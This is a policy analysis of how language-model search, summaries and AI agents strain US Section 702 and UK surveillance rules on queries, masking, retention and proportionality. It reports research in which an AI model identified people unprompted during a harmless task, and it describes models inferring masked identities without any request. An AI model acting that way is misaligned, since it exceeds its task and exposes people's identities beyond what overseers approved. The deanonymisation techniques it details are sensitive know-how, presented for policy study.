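A traditional search engine lists the documents that contain each word, so it can miss a message that expresses the same idea in different words. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, explains how newer search engines address this problem with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The system computes an embedding for every document and every search, then retrieves the documents whose embeddings are closest to that of the search. It often combines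 these results with those of an ordinary word search.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, each with *n* numbers, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of *a*, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose an analyst searches for "sending centrifuge parts abroad", and the embeddings have only three numbers:

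| Text | Machinery | Movement | Family life | Similarity to the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: "sending centrifuge parts abroad" | 4 | 3 | 0 | |
| "The rotors leave Karachi on Tuesday" | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.96 |
| "I'm sending photos of the school play" | 0 | 5 | 12 | 0.23 |

The message about rotors scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. It scores much higher than the message about the school play, even though only the school play message shares a word with the search.

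Real embeddings are much longer. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) used a model that turns each conversation into 3,072 numbers. The individual numbers have no such neat labels, which makes it hard to explain why a message ranked highly. A high score shows only that two texts are about similar things, so an email about rotors for irrigation pumps might rank almost as high as one about centrifuges.

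Searching by meaning also lets an analyst find people without knowing who they are. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of asking who is organising a protest. The system could identify someone who never used the word "protest", even though the analyst never typed that person's name or address.

### Summaries and agents

A language model can read the few hundred messages that a search returns and write a page about them. It can also run the searches itself. A language model that chooses its own next step and uses tools, such as a search engine, to carry it out is called an AI agent.

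In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles profiles of people from the public web. It starts with a name and an employer, writes searches and scores the results for relevance and novelty. It then opens the promising pages, checks that they are about the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes facts in the profile. It then looks for gaps and writes new searches to fill them.

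An agency could run the same loop on its own stored data. An analyst might ask who supplies the engineer in Karachi. From that one question, the agent could find Bilal in the message about rotors, search for Bilal's other contacts, find a shipping company and then look for its customers. Larger jobs can use many agents at once. Anthropic reports on the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model could coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents in the company's own tests.

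Chen and colleagues tried their system on 30 researchers who had agreed to take part, and compared it with human experts:

| Average per person | Facts found | Share correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The team estimated the cost at less than $3 a person. They chose academics partly because academics publish an unusual amount about themselves, so the agent would probably find less about most people on the open web. But an agency's store contains private messages, and today's models are considerably better than those tested.

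### The cost of reading a million messages

Companies charge for language models by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text a model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Two of the cheaper current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, each have a list price of $0.10 per million tokens they read and $0.50 per million they write, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page and OpenAI's price list. The more capable Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

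To estimate the cost of reading a million messages, suppose each has 150 words, or about 200 tokens at four tokens for every three English words. The model also reads 100 tokens of instructions with each message and writes a 50-token reply, enough for a label and a one-sentence summary. In total, it reads 300 million tokens and writes 50 million. An analyst reading 250 words a minute without taking notes would spend 36 seconds on each message.

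| Reader | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | 300 × $0.10 + 50 × $0.50 | $55 |
| The same, at the half-price rate for work that can wait | $55 ÷ 2 | $27.50 |
| Fable 5.2 | 300 × $8 + 50 × $40 | $4,400 |
| An analyst | 1,000,000 × 36 seconds | 10,000 hours |

At 1,600 working hours a year, the analyst would need more than six years. At $50 an hour, the work would cost $500,000, about 9,000 times the price of the small models.

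The real cost to an agency would be higher. Urdu text may need more tokens than English. Having the model write out 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would add $500 at the small models' price. An agency also couldn't send classified messages to an ordinary commercial service, so it would have to pay for secure computers. But even if these factors made the job 100 times as expensive, it would cost $5,500. At the list price, a billion messages would cost $55,000. Goitein thinks the US government now collects roughly a billion internet transactions under Section 702 each year, though one transaction can contain several messages.

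Speech costs more to process. OpenAI's cheaper transcription models cost $0.003 to $0.0045 a minute, so transcribing a million three-minute calls would cost $9,000 to $13,500. One person would need 50,000 hours, or 31 years of working time, to listen to them.

These sums compare only the cost of reading, and a small model will miss hints that an experienced analyst would catch. The model also creates work for analysts, who should check what it finds. If it flags 1 per cent of the million messages, reading those takes 100 hours.

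### Identifying people from a few details

Researchers knew long before language models that a few ordinary facts can single someone out. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to distinguish 87 per cent of Americans. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points in time and space could single out 95 per cent of people in a mobile phone dataset. To identify someone, an attacker still has to match their unique record to one with a name, and the older methods for doing this needed structured data or a lot of manual work.

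Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do the matching from ordinary writing. To be able to check the results, they chose 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the owners' forum accounts, then mixed these accounts with other users' accounts to make a pool of about 89,000. The task was to match each LinkedIn profile to its owner's forum account.

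The system first used a model to summarise what each person's posts revealed, such as jobs, places and interests. It then turned the summaries into embeddings and used cosine similarity to find the 100 closest accounts. Language models compared these in detail, selected the best match or none, and gave a confidence score. The team could raise the minimum score for an answer to count, which improves precision (the share of answers that are right) but lowers recall (the share of people the system correctly finds).

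| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then detailed comparison | 54.2% | 45.1% |

So the full system could link nearly half of these people to their forum accounts while making about one mistake in every 100 answers. Embeddings worked well for producing a shortlist but poorly for picking the right match from it. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell only modestly as the pool grew, from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45 per cent for a million candidates but did not test a pool that large.

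The people in this test had openly linked their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide. In another test, which did not depend on such links, the team split 5,000 Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and tried to match the halves among 10,000 candidates. The system matched about a third of the users at 99 per cent precision. When it had only film discussions to work with, it matched just 8.5 per cent, at 90 per cent precision. That share rose to 48 per cent for users who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both sets of posts. Someone who writes little, or writes about different things under different names, is therefore much safer.

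An agent can also search the open web to identify an anonymous person. Lermen and colleagues gave one the disguised profiles of 338 Hacker News users, and it correctly identified 226 (67 per cent) at 90 per cent precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. They also tried it on interviews with scientists about their use of AI, partly redacted by the publisher. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine, although the team had to judge for itself whether the answers were right.

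*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisited a famous case in which researchers had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named reviews. AI agents had to identify one user among 1,000 from two film ratings, with scores and dates that might be slightly wrong. GPT-5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the original method and 53 per cent for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. The language models' main advantage was therefore that they did not need anyone to design a matching program.

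Ko and colleagues also found that an agent may identify someone without being asked to. In a set of 20 artificial cases, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 while carrying out a harmless analysis task. Telling the models to protect privacy made this less frequent, but it also made them worse at the task. An analyst who asks for a summary of reports that have had names removed could therefore receive a name as well.

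Short messages are harder to link to their authors. Pham and colleagues tried to link anonymous conversations with AI models to users whose earlier conversations they had. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 software developers, but for at most 10 per cent of users in a larger and more general dataset. Rewriting the messages to disguise their style made little difference. To get these results, they accepted a false match for 10 per cent of people who were not among the known users. At that rate, 100,000 such people would produce 10,000 false matches, far too many for an agency to act on.

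Speech transcripts also identify people only weakly. Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked models whether two samples from different podcast episodes came from the same speaker. When they set the threshold so that false matches and missed matches were equally common, the two best models got 25 to 29 per cent wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Models with similar average scores can still differ in ways that matter to an agency. When the researchers allowed only 1 per cent false matches, one model found more than twice as many true matches as another with nearly the same average score.

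An agency would often have more data than these researchers did. It could combine a person's writing with their contacts, locations and IP addresses, so its success rate against an active user might well be higher.

### Inferring private traits

A model may be able to infer sensitive information about someone without knowing their name. A complaint about the wait for a dialysis appointment reveals the writer's illness, and a mention of a late tram and the price of a student ticket narrows down their city and age.

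In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues tested language models on 520 real Reddit profiles, looking for eight traits, and found that the models could infer personal information from the text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also shows which posts led to each guess. It was right 86.7 per cent of the time on a set of made-up profiles with eight traits, and 84.6 per cent on another dataset. It cited supporting posts for more than 98 per cent of its guesses. The figures for the first set suggest that more than one guess in ten was wrong despite having a citation.

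These systems rely mainly on what people discuss, so a transcript contains much less information about the speaker when the topic gives no clue. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked models whether two speakers were the same sex, the better models scored only somewhat above chance, and on age they were close to guessing.

### False alarms among 67 million people

Matching a known account to its owner is easier than finding unknown suspects in a whole population. Suppose a country of 67 million people, roughly the UK's population, contains 1,000 people who are planning serious violence. An agency scans everyone's messages with a program that flags 99 per cent of the real suspects and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

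| | Number of people | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real suspects | 1,000 | 990 |
| Everyone else | 66,999,000 | 66,999 |
| Total | 67,000,000 | 67,989 |

Only 990 of the 67,989 people flagged are real suspects, or about 1.5 per cent. The program correctly clears 999 of every 1,000 innocent people, but there are so many innocent people that those it wrongly flags far outnumber the suspects it finds. This is called the base rate problem. If checking each flagged person took ten hours, checking all of them would take 425 analysts a year.

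Further evidence that is independent of the first result can make the system usable. A second check that is just as accurate but uses different information, such as purchases of chemicals, would flag about 980 of the 990 suspects and only 67 of the 66,999 innocent people. About 94 per cent of the people flagged by both checks would then be real suspects.

A second program that reads the same messages may help much less, because both could be misled by, say, a novelist who emails friends about a fictional bomb plot. If the second program cleared only half of the innocent people, about 33,500 would remain, and fewer than 3 per cent of those still flagged would be real suspects. No later check can recover the ten suspects the first program missed. Checking also intrudes on privacy, because an agency has to look more closely at 67,000 innocent people to clear them.

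It also helps to start with a smaller group. If an agency applies the original program to 1,000 contacts of a known terrorist, ten of whom are involved, it can expect about ten correct flags and one false alarm. The flags are more reliable because contact with a suspect is itself evidence. False alarms are also less of a problem when the agency is looking for something definite, such as a known piece of malicious code, than when it has to judge whether what someone means amounts to "planning violence".

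The same arithmetic applies to finding people's accounts. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when only a fraction π of the people an attacker searches for have a match in the data:

Precision = π × R / (π × R + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

R is recall, W is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it still names an account. As π shrinks, the last term dominates. With R at 99 per cent, W at zero, F at 0.1 per cent and π at 1,000 in 67 million, the formula gives the same 1.5 per cent.

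An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find 9 per cent of matchable people at 90 per cent precision. That would require F, the rate of false matches among people without a match, to be about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 such people, too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in 10,000, so the estimate is much less certain than the results from their main experiments.

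An agency predicting violence would have even more trouble measuring its error rates. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone who never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented an attack. There are also few past attackers to test the model on. The agency might therefore believe its false alarm rate was 0.1 per cent when it was really 1 per cent, which would mean 670,000 false alarms instead of 67,000.

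### Invented output and over-reliance

Language models sometimes produce false or invented statements that read as fluently as accurate ones. In an intelligence report, an invented meeting between the engineer and Bilal would look much like a real one. The models can also produce different answers to the same question.

US intelligence directives require analysts to give the source of each claim in a finished report, describe how reliable that source is, and separate facts from inferences. Just Security doubts that language models can meet these standards, because they produce text from patterns in their training data rather than from identifiable sources. This objection is strong when an analyst asks a model what it already knows about someone, but weaker when the system first retrieves particular messages and the model must cite them, because the analyst can then check the messages. But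 checking takes time, and a model can cite messages and draw the wrong conclusion from them, as the GraphProfiler results suggest.

The work of checking gives analysts a reason not to do it. The profiles that Chen and colleagues' best agent compiled were 93 per cent accurate, but each contained about 96 facts, so six or seven of them were wrong on average. An analyst who checks the first ten and finds no mistake may well trust the rest. According to Just Security, research on automation bias suggests that analysts may trust a language model's output too much, as people tend to do with other machines.

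Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than fabrications. If a summary of 300 messages leaves out the one in which the engineer says the rotors are for a water pump, it may contain no false sentence for the analyst to notice. Someone would probably have to read the originals, or run a second search for evidence of innocence, to find the omission.

### What agencies have disclosed about their use of AI

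Public evidence about agencies' own tools is thin, and its quality varies:

| Use | Basis |
|---|---|
| UK agencies use machine learning to translate, process audio and read text in images | David Anderson's statement to the House of Lords |
| UK agencies use AI to summarise and to profile people | Privacy International's inference |
| The CIA has a tool that automatically processes Section 702 data on arrival, and the NSA has automated processing procedures | Official documents with large redactions |
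| Those CIA and NSA systems resemble a search engine with a language model | Inference in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* |
| The US military used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and to choose targets in Iran | Press reports |

The inference about the CIA and NSA is plausible. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* notes that the CIA tool apparently prepares data as it comes in and then does nothing more until someone queries it, much as a search engine builds its index in advance. Leaked NSA documents also describe tools that work like search engines. However, an ordinary word index works the same way, so the unredacted text doesn't show that either agency uses embeddings or a language model.

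The evidence about Claude is also indirect. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave companies including Anthropic and OpenAI contracts for access to their technology, and the government later cleared some models to handle classified information. This makes it easier for an intelligence agency to use them. But the press reports don't establish that any agency has used Claude to read a store of intercepted emails, which is a different task from choosing military targets.

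Any FISA Court analysis of AI in the Section 702 programme remains classified, according to Just Security. The US government has not disclosed whether it uses safeguards such as requiring models to cite retrieved documents. No agency in either country has published error rates for a language model it uses on intercepted communications, so outsiders can't use real figures in the false alarm calculation.

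## How AI analysis strains rules written for human analysts

A language model could read every message the NSA has collected from an engineer in Karachi before an analyst opened any of them. Much of the rest of surveillance law depends on whether that reading counts as a search or an interference with privacy. If it does, the agency must justify each pass over its stored data. If only a person's reading counts, software can go through everything, and the requirements for approval and record-keeping apply only when someone asks to see a result.

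### The human observability argument

Most legal scholars who have written on the subject think a computer cannot invade privacy by itself, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*. They reason that privacy protects people from the judgement of others, and a program that sorts email forms no opinion of the sender. Orin Kerr, a law professor, similarly interprets Supreme Court decisions to mean that a search occurs when information is exposed to human observation. But he excludes searches that use AI from his argument because it is so hard to see how a model reaches its results.

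The FISA Court has described a hypothetical case that is hard to reconcile with this view. A program could read an American's messages and add the writer to a no-fly list, preventing them from boarding a plane, without anyone looking at the messages or the decision.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* therefore proposes a broader test of whether an automated system makes private information observable. Under this test, information needs no legal scrutiny while it stays inside the system, however much the software has sorted it. A court should examine what the system did once the information appears on an analyst's screen or leads to a visible action, such as a refused boarding pass, but that alone doesn't make the system unlawful.

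The test works well for a search index, which reveals nothing until someone uses it, but less well for a store in which a model has already written a profile of every correspondent. Under the test, these profiles are as inert as unsorted emails, although a thief, a careless official or a future government could do far more with them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove counts some ways of making private information more accessible as harms in themselves, an approach that fits the profiles better.

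The European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch* that interference with privacy begins with interception and increases as the process continues. Automated analysis therefore needs some justification even if nobody sees the result. However, the judges described a process in which machines applied selectors and people then interpreted the messages. A language model can do both at once, so it could carry out the more intrusive work at a stage where the court expected only filtering.

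Profiling is the main reason to doubt that it should matter so much whether a human or a machine does the reading. If a model reads a complaint about dialysis and adds "serious health problem" to a file, an official who sees only those words has learned the complaint's most sensitive fact and can act on it, even though no human has read the complaint. If the model was wrong, the person described in the file is worse off than if someone had read the original.

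### Automated processing by the NSA and CIA

The FISA Court first approved rules for automated work of this kind in 2023, when the NSA added a new definition of "processing" to its procedures. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) describes processing as putting information into an intelligible form or organising it, for example by labelling or indexing, before an analyst runs a query. A program that transcribes the engineer's calls and indexes the words is processing those calls.

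The definition of processing covers machine actions designed to "identify, curate, label, or organize" information. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sets out two exclusions. An action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if, without human inspection, it produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention. The automatic no-fly listing would fall under the second exclusion.

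The court reasoned that a query is an act of retrieval, a single action that runs from the search term to the returned message, so preparing data for a later query isn't a query. The judge also wrote that an algorithm that retrieves and analyses Americans' information can harm them much as a human analyst can. The court therefore distinguished preparing information from using it, and a machine can do either.

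On the same reasoning, the court approved a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger pool of collected data. Analysts still had to submit an ordinary query to see anything in the smaller sets, which were less likely to contain Americans' information. The court thought automated processing intruded on privacy much less than human review did and might even protect privacy.

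In April 2024 the court considered a CIA tool meant "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. The details are redacted, but when analysts run a query they can choose whether to draw on the data the tool has prepared, and the tool then returns only information related to their search terms. ODNI (2024) summarises the ruling as finding that the tool works without involving a query. The CIA's procedures had no definition of processing, so the court extended the reasoning it had used for the NSA.

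This line is weak because the word "label" covers both organising a message, as when a program marks it "Urdu", and drawing a conclusion about its sender, such as "sympathetic to protesters". Until someone uses the second kind of label, producing it may count as no more than processing the message. An agency could then label every correspondent in advance, and the first query would retrieve conclusions that nobody had to justify reaching. A court could answer that producing such a label is already intelligence analysis, but the published parts of the rulings don't settle the point.

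FISA's definition of a query has no exception for processing, so another court might also distinguish queries from processing differently. In March 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved NSA querying procedures identical to ones it had already accepted, which suggests the definition was still in force. The March 2026 opinion, which EPIC is suing to obtain, may have changed it.

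### Query approval and logging

The query rules assume that an agency doesn't know what its stored data contains until someone searches it. CERL, a US centre for ethics and the rule of law, says that the content of a message and the identities of the people in it remain unknown until a query extracts it. That was roughly true of unread email, but it is less true if a model has summarised each message on arrival, even if no employee has read the summaries.

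The rules are also written for searches in which someone looks up a particular American by name, address or number. The extra approvals and record-keeping required for Americans depend on that search term. According to ODNI, even the FBI's special approvals for searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures depend on using a term reasonably believed to identify one. An agent who asks an AI system which clergy have been in contact with a foreign charity has not entered a term that identifies any of them.

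A search by meaning is still a query because it uses words to retrieve messages, so the general standard applies. But the additional protection for Americans may no longer apply.

An AI agent that runs its own searches raises a different problem, because each search needs a written justification beforehand. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that current AI probably can't supply one without first looking at the protected data, and concludes that a human analyst must start every query. This goes slightly too far, because an agent that has lawfully retrieved the message about rotors could write, "Bilal appears to ship the parts, so a search for Bilal is likely to find the buyer", which is as good as many human justifications.

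The practical difficulty is the number of approvals an AI agent would need. If an agent runs 200 searches in an hour and one in ten is for an American, the NSA's legal office receives 20 requests. At 15 minutes each, a lawyer would need five hours to review them. The agency could make the agent wait, losing much of the advantage of using one, or the lawyer could approve the requests in bulk, which would remove much of the protection that review provides.

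AI analysis has fewer rules to strain under Executive Order 12333. According to Just Security, when the FBI searches for Americans in data collected under that order, it has no specific querying rules and must only meet a general requirement that its activities serve a valid purpose and comply with the law.

### Masking

Masking relies on readers having to make a recorded request to learn who "US person 1" is. Analysts could always try to guess, but guessing across hundreds of reports usually took too long to be worthwhile.

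While doing another task, a model can identify a US person whose name is withheld from intelligence reports. Suppose one report mentions a US person with a relative who works in engineering in Karachi, another a US person employed at a Chicago dental practice, and a third a US person who flew to Pakistan in May. A model that processes all three, along with purchased location data, may infer that they describe the same person and identify who it is. Just Security warns that this can happen without a specific request or an obvious paper trail, and that the inference can still affect which databases an analyst searches next.

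The rule's wording still covers an analyst who requests a name, but it doesn't clearly cover one who works the name out, because that analyst hasn't asked anyone to reveal it. A name worked out this way may also be wrong, whereas an agency that unmasks someone knows whose communications it collected.

### Retention

The five-year limit matters because analysts never get to most of the data, and so never mark it as foreign intelligence that the agency can keep. Just Security describes how a model could review nearly all of it and draft a reason for keeping each item, leaving a senior official to sign. An official who received 10,000 such reasons a week and spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 83 hours a week. Analysts may also choose to keep more data, hoping that a model will later find a connection they missed.

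In that case, the limit would still apply as written, but to much less data. The same tool could also mark Americans' irrelevant messages for deletion years before the deadline. The agencies have no duty to look for such messages, so they have little legal reason to use the tool that way.

The rules are less clear about what the model produces. The procedures of the National Counterterrorism Center, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quotes, define "raw" information as material in substantially its original format, or processed only as far as necessary for someone to evaluate it. A model's profile of the cousin, drawn from 300 emails, doesn't fit either description well. If the agency must delete the emails in 2032, it needs a rule on whether to delete the profile too.

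### Purpose limits

A purpose limit works best when people find only what they look for. An analyst who searches for centrifuge parts may come across evidence of tax fraud, but only by accident and in the messages the search returned. A model that reads all the stored messages to look for centrifuge parts could also note every apparent crime with almost no extra computation.

The rules allow agencies to pass on some of what they find in this way. When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considered the drugs certification, it thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the communications collected would not be foreign intelligence, and expected them to contain more evidence of ordinary drug crime by Americans than other collection does. The FBI may not search this data for its investigations, but the NSA and CIA may give the FBI evidence of drug offences that they find. The number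 of such referrals depends partly on how much human analysts have time to read. The wording would also allow the agencies to find and refer evidence using a model, on a scale that the court may not have considered.

A purpose can also cover a whole population. In 2023 the court approved changes to the NSA's procedures for vetting foreigners who want to travel or immigrate to the United States, so that the agency could check them for links to terrorism. ODNI says the government uses Section 702 data for this vetting. The purpose is specific, but it does not depend on anything about the individual applicant, so it does little to limit how many people the agency searches for.

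### Operational purposes and proportionality in the UK

The British rules contain a similar assumption. Operational purposes limit what an agency may select for examination, and the 2016 Act treats examination as something people do. If a model reads 50,000 messages and an analyst sees a one-paragraph answer, it is unclear whether the agency has selected all 50,000 messages for examination, only the three that the answer relies on, or none.

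The last reading would let an agency avoid the rule by never opening an original, and a court would probably resist it. An answer that conveys what a message says reveals its content, just as a quotation would. But the Act doesn't state this, and the first reading would make almost any use of a model hard to justify.

Proportionality adapts more easily because it has no fixed wording about who reads the data. Article 8 requires officials to count automated analysis as part of the intrusion, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give it. Analysts could once estimate an intrusion from the number of messages they would open. Giving machine-read messages the same weight would make every search of a large store look disproportionate, and nearly every search would look harmless if officials ignored them.

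A 2020 study for GCHQ by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, set out arguments that software can reduce intrusion, because analysts see fewer irrelevant messages, and that it can increase intrusion by processing material an agency would otherwise never have examined. GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics, *Pioneering a New National Security*, presented AI as support for analysts, with people remaining accountable for decisions. That commitment is valuable when an official decides whether to arrest someone, but less helpful in deciding how many people's messages the software may process beforehand.

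Ardi Janjeva, Muffy Calder and Marion Oswald wrote *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023) for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The report proposes that officials assess an automated tool under six headings: the datasets, the results, human inspection, the tool's design, data management, and timeliness and resources. A tool that shows an analyst a single name might intrude less under "human inspection" but more under "results" if the name comes with a guess about the person's politics. The Technology Advisory Panel has since produced its own aid for assessing whether a use of AI is proportionate.

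These frameworks improve the questions officials ask, but they provide no standard for weighing machine reading against human reading, so two careful officials could fill in the same form and disagree. The frameworks also have less legal force than the Act, so an agency that uses them badly has not necessarily broken the law.

### Who is organising the march?

Suppose the NSA has intelligence that a foreign government is paying for a march in Chicago. An analyst asks the agency's system, "Who is organising Saturday's march?" The engineer's emails include one from the cousin: "The coaches are booked for Saturday. Everyone meets at the station at ten." The email doesn't mention a march, but the model links it to the march and names the cousin. GCHQ has similar intelligence about a march in London, asks the same question and finds a similar email from the Londoner to her friend in New York.

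| Step | NSA, under Section 702 | GCHQ, under a bulk interception warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Software indexes the emails in advance | Processing, so no query | Nobody has examined anything, but Article 8 already applies |
| The analyst asks who is organising the march | A query, which needs a foreign intelligence purpose and specific facts | Needs an operational purpose, necessity and proportionality |
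| The system names someone | Probably no extra approval | Probably no extra warrant |
| The system searches for that person's other messages by name | Written facts and the legal office's approval | A targeted examination warrant, if GCHQ knows she is in the British Islands |
| The system maps the person's contacts from metadata | The general query standard | The bulk warrant is enough, for an operational purpose |

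The first human step offers some protection. If the analyst were merely curious about the march, the question would be unlawful in both countries, because a peaceful protest is not foreign intelligence and would be hard to fit under a British operational purpose. The question is arguably lawful only because of the intelligence about foreign money.

The rules come closest to failing at the third step. An American lawyer could argue that "the organiser of Saturday's march in Chicago" identifies a US person, just as "the governor of Illinois" does. The analyst could reply that the organiser might be a foreign agent, and that the question contained no name. The British Islands safeguard has the same gap, because anyone planning a London march is probably in Britain, but GCHQ doesn't yet know who the organiser is.

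The ordinary safeguards apply again by the fourth step. In both countries, an agent that goes on to search for the named person should stop and wait for approval. But approval will be easier to obtain because the analyst already has a name and a reason to be suspicious. Much of the damage may also have been done by then, since the cousin now under suspicion may have booked the coaches for a wedding.

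### How software can protect privacy

Using a language model can reduce the number of people whose messages an analyst reads. A search for the word "march" might return 2,000 messages, many of them about the month, and an analyst working without a model would have to read enough of each to reject the irrelevant ones. If a model narrowed the results to 20, the analyst would not see the other 1,980. This protects privacy because people remember what they read, gossip about it and recognise their neighbours in it, while a properly isolated program does not.

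For this reason, the British interception code has long directed the agencies to use automated systems, where technically possible, to select what analysts may examine. The FISA Court's view that processing may increase privacy relies on the same idea.

Software can also keep better records than people do. A system can log the analyst's question, every search the agent ran, every message it retrieved and every name it reported. An inspector could then replay the march search and see that the answer rested on a single email about coaches, which is impossible with an analyst's thoughts. But inspectors can only replay what the agency chose to log. The FBI had no historical record of the use of its Advanced Filter Function, an ordinary software tool, because it hadn't treated a click as a query.

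The most useful protection may be a program that enforces rules before anyone breaks them. It could block a search for the cousin until approval arrives, hide names by default, check whether a person seems to be in Britain, or delete a profile along with the emails used to build it. Human analysts have to remember these rules even when busy, and many recorded breaches come from misunderstandings and typing errors.

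How far this argument extends depends on what else the system can do. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) that a drug-detection dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, largely because the sniff reveals only whether drugs are present. A program that reported only known malicious code would be comparable, but a general language model could also report private content, such as diary entries, if someone asked.

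Reducing the reading each question requires also encourages agencies to ask more questions. In the example, the model reduces an analyst's reading from 2,000 messages to 20. If the agency then asks 100 times as many questions, its staff will read as many messages as before, but the software will have examined far more people's lives. The reduction in reading therefore protects privacy only if something other than analysts' time limits the number of questions.

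### Redefining a query

Congress could deal with the march search by treating any output about an identifiable American as a query about that person. The system would have to withhold the cousin's name until the analyst had written down specific facts and obtained approval. The rule would also apply when a model inferred a masked name, since the output would identify someone. A description such as "a dental receptionist in Chicago with a cousin in Karachi" would count too, if the law defined "identifiable" to include anyone whose identity a reader could work out.

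The drawback is that ordinary answers mention many people. If an analyst asks for a summary of the engineer's correspondence and the summary names 40 Americans, the rule would require 40 approvals for information the analyst could lawfully get by reading the emails. Lawyers would soon approve these requests without much thought. The system would also have to determine who is American, which might mean looking more closely at everyone mentioned.

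A narrower version would require approval only when the output singles out someone who is not already a target. In a summary of the engineer's emails, the other Americans would appear as "US person 1" and so on. The answer about the march would read, "A US person appears to be organising it." To get the name, the analyst would have to explain why it was necessary, and an approver could look at the email about coaches before releasing the name. This would extend masking from finished reports to the analyst's own screen. It would slow urgent work, so it would need an exception for threats to life. Other details in an answer could also still identify the person.

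Some reformers would instead widen the definition to include any search for information about a US person, however the system retrieves it. That would probably cover the question about Chicago, because the organiser of a march there is likely to be American. It would not clearly cover "Who supplies the engineer?", even if the answer turned out to be a company in Ohio, because a rule based on what the analyst is looking for misses people the analyst didn't expect to find.

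*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* reads the FISA Court's rulings as requiring a human to start every query. That requirement would make no difference to the first answer, because an analyst typed the question. It would stop the agent's later search for the cousin's other messages. That protection is worth having, but the existing approvals should stop the search anyway.

Just Security recommends that Congress require agencies to disclose how their models are trained and how well they perform, and to show that the rules on retention, masking and querying still work when analysts use the models. Before using a system, an agency could test it on hundreds of questions like the one about the march and report how often it named an American without triggering an approval. Such testing would not forbid anything, and much of the result might be secret, but it would provide a measured failure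 rate in place of arguments about wording.

Parliament would need to change two things to close the same gap. It could extend "examination" to automated analysis that produces information about an identifiable person, so that the operational purpose requirement clearly covered the model's work. It would also have to apply the British Islands safeguard to results as well as search criteria. Once there was reason to think the Londoner was in Britain, GCHQ's system would then withhold her name and the content of her email until the agency obtained a targeted examination warrant. GCHQ could fairly object that it sometimes needs to know who someone is before it can justify a warrant. A short period of access with a senior official's approval, like the five working days it already has when a target flies into London, would answer much of that objection.

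## Who checks the agencies and what they have found

Legal limits on surveillance depend on someone noticing when an agency breaks them, whether a person or a program read the data. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner does most of that work, alongside a tribunal that hears complaints and a committee of parliamentarians. In the United States, a secret court, an oversight board, inspectors general and several congressional committees share it.

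### What each body can see, order and publish

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Any agency record the office needs, with inspectors on site | Can refuse a warrant | A yearly report, once the Prime Minister has checked it for secrets |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal (UK) | Both sides' evidence, including secret evidence | Compensation, deletion of data, an end to a warrant | Judgments, without the secret parts |
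| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Agency information, unless a minister withholds it | Nothing | Reports, after the Prime Minister removes sensitive passages |
| FISA Court (US) | The government's applications and its reports of breaches | Changes to procedures, or an end to collection | Redacted opinions, often late |
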